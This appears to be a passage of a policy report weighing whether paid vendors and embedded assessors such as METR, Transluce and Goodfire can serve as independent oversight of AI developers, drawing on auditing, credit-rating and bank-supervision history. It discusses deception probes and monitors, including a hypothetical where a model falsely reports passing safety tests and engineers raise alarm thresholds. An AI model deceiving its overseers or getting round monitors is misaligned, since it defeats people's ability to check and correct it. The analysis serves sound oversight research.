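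Outside assessors can tell the public something about evidence that stays confidential. In October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers couldn't examine these examples, but without METR's access they would have had only Anthropic's account.

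### Whether the limits are justified

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly to its limits on access. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz calls the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, and gives OpenAI credit for agreeing to this voluntarily. But he concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Researchers interviewed by NPR had similar worries. According to 凤凰网, critics of Anthropic's programme point to possible conflicts of interest and past failures in the auditing industry, and want stronger government regulation.

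Anthropic says it keeps some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of training and computing, because it is commercially sensitive. Both are stronger reasons for limiting what assessors publish than for limiting what they see, because letting six people look at a training record is much less risky than putting it on the internet.

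Outside access still carries risk. Assessors remember what they read, and METR's security incidents in 2026 give developers a reason to be careful. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security problems, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a developer could use the same power to turn away a researcher who had criticised it. The published terms don't require OpenAI to explain a rejection, so it would be useful to require it to give Transluce a written reason.

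Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't normally reject them or decide which records they may read, though much of what they find stays confidential. METR has a weaker right to see information but more freedom to publish it. That can serve the public well if METR sees the important evidence, and for now its access depends on Anthropic's continued cooperation.

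Governments may take a larger role. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access, independence and funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic announced it would pay Accenture but said that pooled or government funding would be better.

But more access won't make the results comparable. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that assessors' inconsistent methods make their findings hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around an agent. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying different questions, so they cover more topics but have few chances to confirm one another's results. Asking two of them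 to examine the same training run separately would show how much the conclusions depend on the assessor.

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. If the other assessors did the same, readers could more easily tell whether a reassuring report reflected a safer model or an assessor who had seen less.

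## Whether a paid vendor can serve as an oversight layer

An oversight layer is a party that can find a problem, report it to someone other than the party that caused it, and influence what happens next. A vendor that reads activations can often do the first, but whether it can do the other two depends largely on whom it works for.

### Customers, executives and the public

A bank that runs an open-weight model and buys a vendor's monitor gets real oversight of that model, because the model's developer doesn't pay the vendor and can't suppress an alarm, and the bank can shut its agent down. The vendor has a motive to exaggerate dangers, because worried banks are more likely to buy monitors, but the bank can check alarms against its own records. With a closed model, the vendor can't offer this service unless the developer agrees.

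A developer's executives also need a check on their engineers, who may miss a model's faults or be slow to mention them. A vendor can help provide one, much as an internal audit department does. Goodfire's work at OpenAI comes close to this, but its findings go mainly to the researchers whose training runs it examines. It would be a better check if someone above those researchers also received the findings.

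The public needs to hear what executives might prefer to keep quiet, but a vendor can do excellent work for the bank and the executives without telling the public anything.

### Five conditions

To check a developer on the public's behalf, a vendor needs enough access, competence, independence from the developer, freedom to report, and the power to cause a response. Lacking any one of these can make the check fail, even if the vendor has the other four. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third of cases ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

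Goodfire does well on access, since it is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose published terms clearly include model internals. But a developer can limit access at any time. On 4 December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its programme, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo was free to complain in public, but a vendor hoping for a larger contract might have accepted the limits and said nothing.

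Competence is less of a problem than it may seem. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, Apollo, security companies and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise but lack a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. But being able to read a model's activations doesn't qualify a vendor to judge the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's software, hardware and management together, because the whole can be unsafe even when one part looks safe. Goodfire, for example, could find a sign of deception in a model but be poorly placed to discover why managers ignored it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors with different skills form consortia.

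Freedom to report can matter even when the disagreement is small. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had seen the private report could have made that correction, and an ordinary confidentiality clause would have prevented a vendor from publishing it.

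The power to cause a response is the hardest condition to meet. None of the terms published in 2026 lets an assessor delay a release or order a repair. A monitoring vendor's software can block a model's action within seconds, which auditors cannot do. But this gives the vendor no power over the developer, which can raise the monitor's threshold or turn the monitor off.

### Owners, clients and donors

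The vendors differ most from the nonprofits in their independence. Goodfire publicly lists Anthropic among its investors, and OpenAI has named Goodfire as an assessor. The Information reports that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. It also reports that the two companies discussed a possible partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire.

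Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but the prospect of a sale could still affect its judgement. If a damning report on OpenAI's models made a future $5 billion sale one percentage point less likely, it would cost Goodfire's owners $50 million on average, as much as the company raised in its Series A.

Anthropic has conflicting interests because it is both an investor in Goodfire and a competitor of OpenAI. It would profit if OpenAI bought Goodfire, and it might also gain from a report that embarrassed OpenAI. There is no public evidence that either developer has tried to influence Goodfire's findings. But a sceptical reader could suspect a motive behind either a favourable or an unfavourable report, and the public doesn't know how large Anthropic's stake is or whether OpenAI pays for the assessment.

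Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but existing rules don't quite cover a rival developer that holds equity in the evaluator.

Accenture's conflict of interest is easier to see. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were setting up a joint business group around Claude and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The evaluation fees may matter little to Accenture, which has annual revenue of around $70 billion. Even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture, the fees would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of revenue. The larger problem is that Accenture sells services built on Claude, so an alarming verdict on Claude would hurt its own business.

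On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 researchers and other experts published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Accenture clearly doesn't meet one of the letter's conditions, that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with AI developers.

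METR and Transluce take no payment for their work inside the developers, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

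Gyges also objects that METR refuses developers' cash but accepts free use of their models, which is what developers sell. The amounts are large. In 2026, an attacker with METR's stolen key used up free credits worth about $600,000.

Gyges is also concerned about donations to METR. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, once funded the organisation from which METR grew. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR but admits having no proof.

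These ties are conflicts of interest, but METR has not been lenient with Anthropic. Since Gyges wrote in September, METR has published the 1.97 figure and its view that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested. A donor's interest is also a less direct conflict than a fee, because Anthropic can't cancel a grant that somebody else made. Still, donors who own Anthropic shares could lose money if METR's findings lowered the company's value.

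Gyges's objections about size and authority are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. A vendor could solve the size problem by hiring, but the company it monitors could still end its access.

### When a probe finds deception

Suppose a vendor has built a deception probe for a developer that provides a third of its income. Three weeks before the developer plans to release a new model, the probe raises an alarm in 40 sessions in which the model reported that its safety tests had gone well. Most alarms for rare misconduct can be false, so somebody has to examine the sessions. Who finds out depends on the contract:

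| Arrangement | Who learns first | Who hears next | Can the developer keep it from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool licence | The developer's engineers | Anyone they choose to tell | Yes |
| Consulting contract | The vendor's staff | The developer's managers | Yes |
| Embedded assessment on Transluce's terms | The assessor's staff | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | Yes, while the model remains internal |
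| Statutory audit, modelled on US financial law | The auditor's staff | Management, the board and then a regulator | Perhaps, but not from the regulator |

Under a tool licence, the developer runs the software itself, and the vendor may never learn of the alarms. An engineer who decides the alarms are false can stop them by raising the threshold, and nobody outside the company can check whether the engineer was right.

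Under a consulting contract, the vendor's staff can examine the sessions and press the developer to delay the release. If the developer refuses, they can end the contract, but their company would lose a third of its income. The confidentiality clause would probably still apply, so the public would learn at most that the two companies had stopped working together.

Transluce has a better route for reporting problems, because its complete findings also go to a board committee and the executives can't keep a problem to themselves. But it can't publish results about an internal model. Goodfire's published terms contain no reference to a board committee and no promise to publish any particular finding.

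No country yet requires a statutory audit of this kind for AI models, but US securities law shows how one might work. An audit firm that finds a probable illegal act at a public company must make sure management and the board's audit committee know. If the act is serious and management doesn't deal with it, the firm reports to the full board, which has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the firm doesn't receive a copy of that notice, it must send the SEC its own report within another business day, even if it resigns.

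An AI version would need a clear trigger, because deception by a model isn't in itself illegal and a regulator couldn't handle every false alarm. The duty might begin when the vendor has examined the sessions and found no innocent explanation. California's SB 53 already has a narrower rule. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer initially decides whether the 40 sessions qualify, and the vendor has no duty to report them.

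### Auditors, rating agencies and bank examiners

Other industries have long relied on private companies to examine the clients that pay them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen could have lost both kinds of work if it had challenged Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

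The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left clients paying their auditors but barred audit firms from selling those clients certain other services, including internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. Independent directors, not executives, now hire the auditor, and the lead partner must hand over to another partner after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them.

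The ban on auditors designing their clients' systems would also suit AI monitoring, because a vendor that built a developer's monitor and then judged whether it worked would be assessing its own product. Goodfire's role at OpenAI resembles internal auditing, so under a similar rule it could keep doing that work but couldn't also issue the public assessment.

The rest of the financial auditing model is harder to apply to AI. Accountants had shared standards and a legal monopoly on a service that every listed company had to buy. An AI developer that dislikes its assessor can replace it with a firm that uses different methods, and can often do without an assessor altogether.

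Credit ratings show what may happen when clients can shop around. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have paid the main agencies to rate them. For complex mortgage securities, an agency often earned its full fee only if the issuer used its rating, so a strict agency could lose business to a lenient one. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating that year were eventually downgraded. The agencies also relied on bad models and bad data, so the fees don't fully explain the downgrades.

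AI assessment has the same weakness wherever developers choose their own assessors. Assessors face less pressure than rating agencies for now, because a bond's rating directly affects the issuer's borrowing costs, while few customers yet choose a model by its assessor's verdict. Supporters of assessment want verdicts to decide who wins contracts, but that would increase the pressure on assessors.

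Anthropic prefers to compare its embedded assessors to bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees. An examiner paid for by the company it examines can therefore still be independent if that company can't choose the examiner, refuse the fee or end the examination.

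METR has none of those protections at Anthropic. Gyges thinks the comparison is so misleading that it could damage efforts to create real regulation, and points out that a bank can't opt out of supervision.

Even legal authority doesn't guarantee a response. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

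### What vendors can offer

The best argument for vendors is that they can grow quickly and public bodies may not. NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on communications policy, has acknowledged that there may be too few AI evaluators and that they may lack resources and independence. It favours more federal support for them, and wants the government to be able to run its own evaluations as a backstop. Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation services and so has an interest in the question, says the US government has no permanent, independent capability of this kind.

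Private companies can raise far more money. Accenture's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, 20 times the RAND grant that METR received. Vendors can also pay salaries closer to those of AI developers, and a company with many customers can spread the cost of a tool among them. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers partly because nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe. A profitable industry would attract people to that problem, while the strongest independent groups now depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

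Defenders of vendors can also point to reputation. A vendor with many customers would lose a great deal if they learned that it had hidden a serious problem for one of them. Let $F$ be the future income a vendor expects from a developer, and $q$ the chance that an unwelcome report would end it. Let $L$ be the business the vendor would lose elsewhere if its silence became public, and $d$ the chance that this happens. A vendor that cared only about money would keep quiet if

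$$qF > dL$$

Suppose $F$ is $30 million, $q$ is 50% and $L$ is $100 million. If the public has a 5% chance of finding out, then on average silence costs the vendor $5 million and saves it $15 million. If an inspector who reads the vendor's files raises that chance to 20%, the average cost rises to $20 million and the vendor does better by reporting.

Reputation deters a vendor from staying silent about problems only if someone is likely to discover the silence. Arthur Andersen and the credit rating agencies had many customers and valuable reputations, yet both failed seriously. A monitoring vendor's silence could be even harder to discover, because the evidence would be on the developer's servers.

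### Making vendors less dependent

Several proposals try to keep the vendors' money and skill while reducing their dependence on developers. Some only tell readers how far to trust an assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this:

| Level | What it means | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended as the starting point for leading developers |
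| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help a bank interpret a reassuring report. An assessor that saw only tests and transcripts chosen by the developer couldn't honestly claim AAL-4, however skilled its staff. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions change. For a probe, these would include the model version and the alarm threshold. Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain work from it, but the levels would also expose the limits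 of their own assessments.

The AEF-1 standard covers the terms on which evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum says METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters. The signatories of the forum's letter go further in some respects, calling for a time limit on the redaction process, direct contact between evaluators and developers' boards, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. In the case of the 40 suspicious sessions, a time limit would stop the developer from delaying the report indefinitely by arguing over redactions. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can choose an assessor who doesn't use it.

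Pooled funding would weaken the financial link between a developer and its assessor. Developers would pay into a common fund, and independent managers would use it to pay the assessors. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and it would prefer pooled or government money to paying Accenture itself. Tech Policy Press published a plan for such a fund, run by an outside manager, that would require assessors to have, among other things, a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security. An outside manager would also reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money.

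A voluntary pool could still run out of money if several developers disliked the results and stopped contributing. Compulsory fees like those banks pay would prevent this, but they require legislation.

Assigning auditors would go further, because a developer would no longer choose who examines it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this approach in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. This reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much assignment would achieve alone.

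Deception in a language model is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, and far fewer people know how to do it. With so few qualified assessors, a body that assigned them would soon run into conflicts of interest such as Anthropic's stake in Goodfire. Industries also resist having assessors assigned to them. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law called for a study first, and the SEC never set up the system.

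Brundage and colleagues recommend that a body like the PCAOB oversee AI auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. It could inspect a vendor's files, which would make it riskier for the vendor to stay silent about problems. It would have little power over a developer that simply declined an audit, so they also suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy. Insurers could add pressure, since they have good reason to want an honest assessment of disasters they would have to pay for. Fortune's article argues that they can't yet price catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessment.

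The remedy that would require the least new law is to separate the company that makes the monitoring tool from the organisation that judges the developer. A vendor like Goodfire could fit and maintain the probe, while METR or Transluce chose the tests, set the threshold for a serious finding and reported the result. The nonprofits would need a similar rule, because an assessor with a monitoring product to sell has a reason to find fault with a developer's own monitors. Transluce makes a tool for analysing agents, and Apollo Research promotes its product, Watcher, on the page that announces its OpenAI assessment.

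Separating the toolmaker from the judge takes away the toolmaker's control over whether bad results are reported. If the probe's alarms went to the developer's engineers and the judge at the same time, an engineer could raise the alarm threshold after 40 suspicious sessions, but the judge would already have the list of those sessions. Separation doesn't make the toolmaker independent, because the developer may still pay it.
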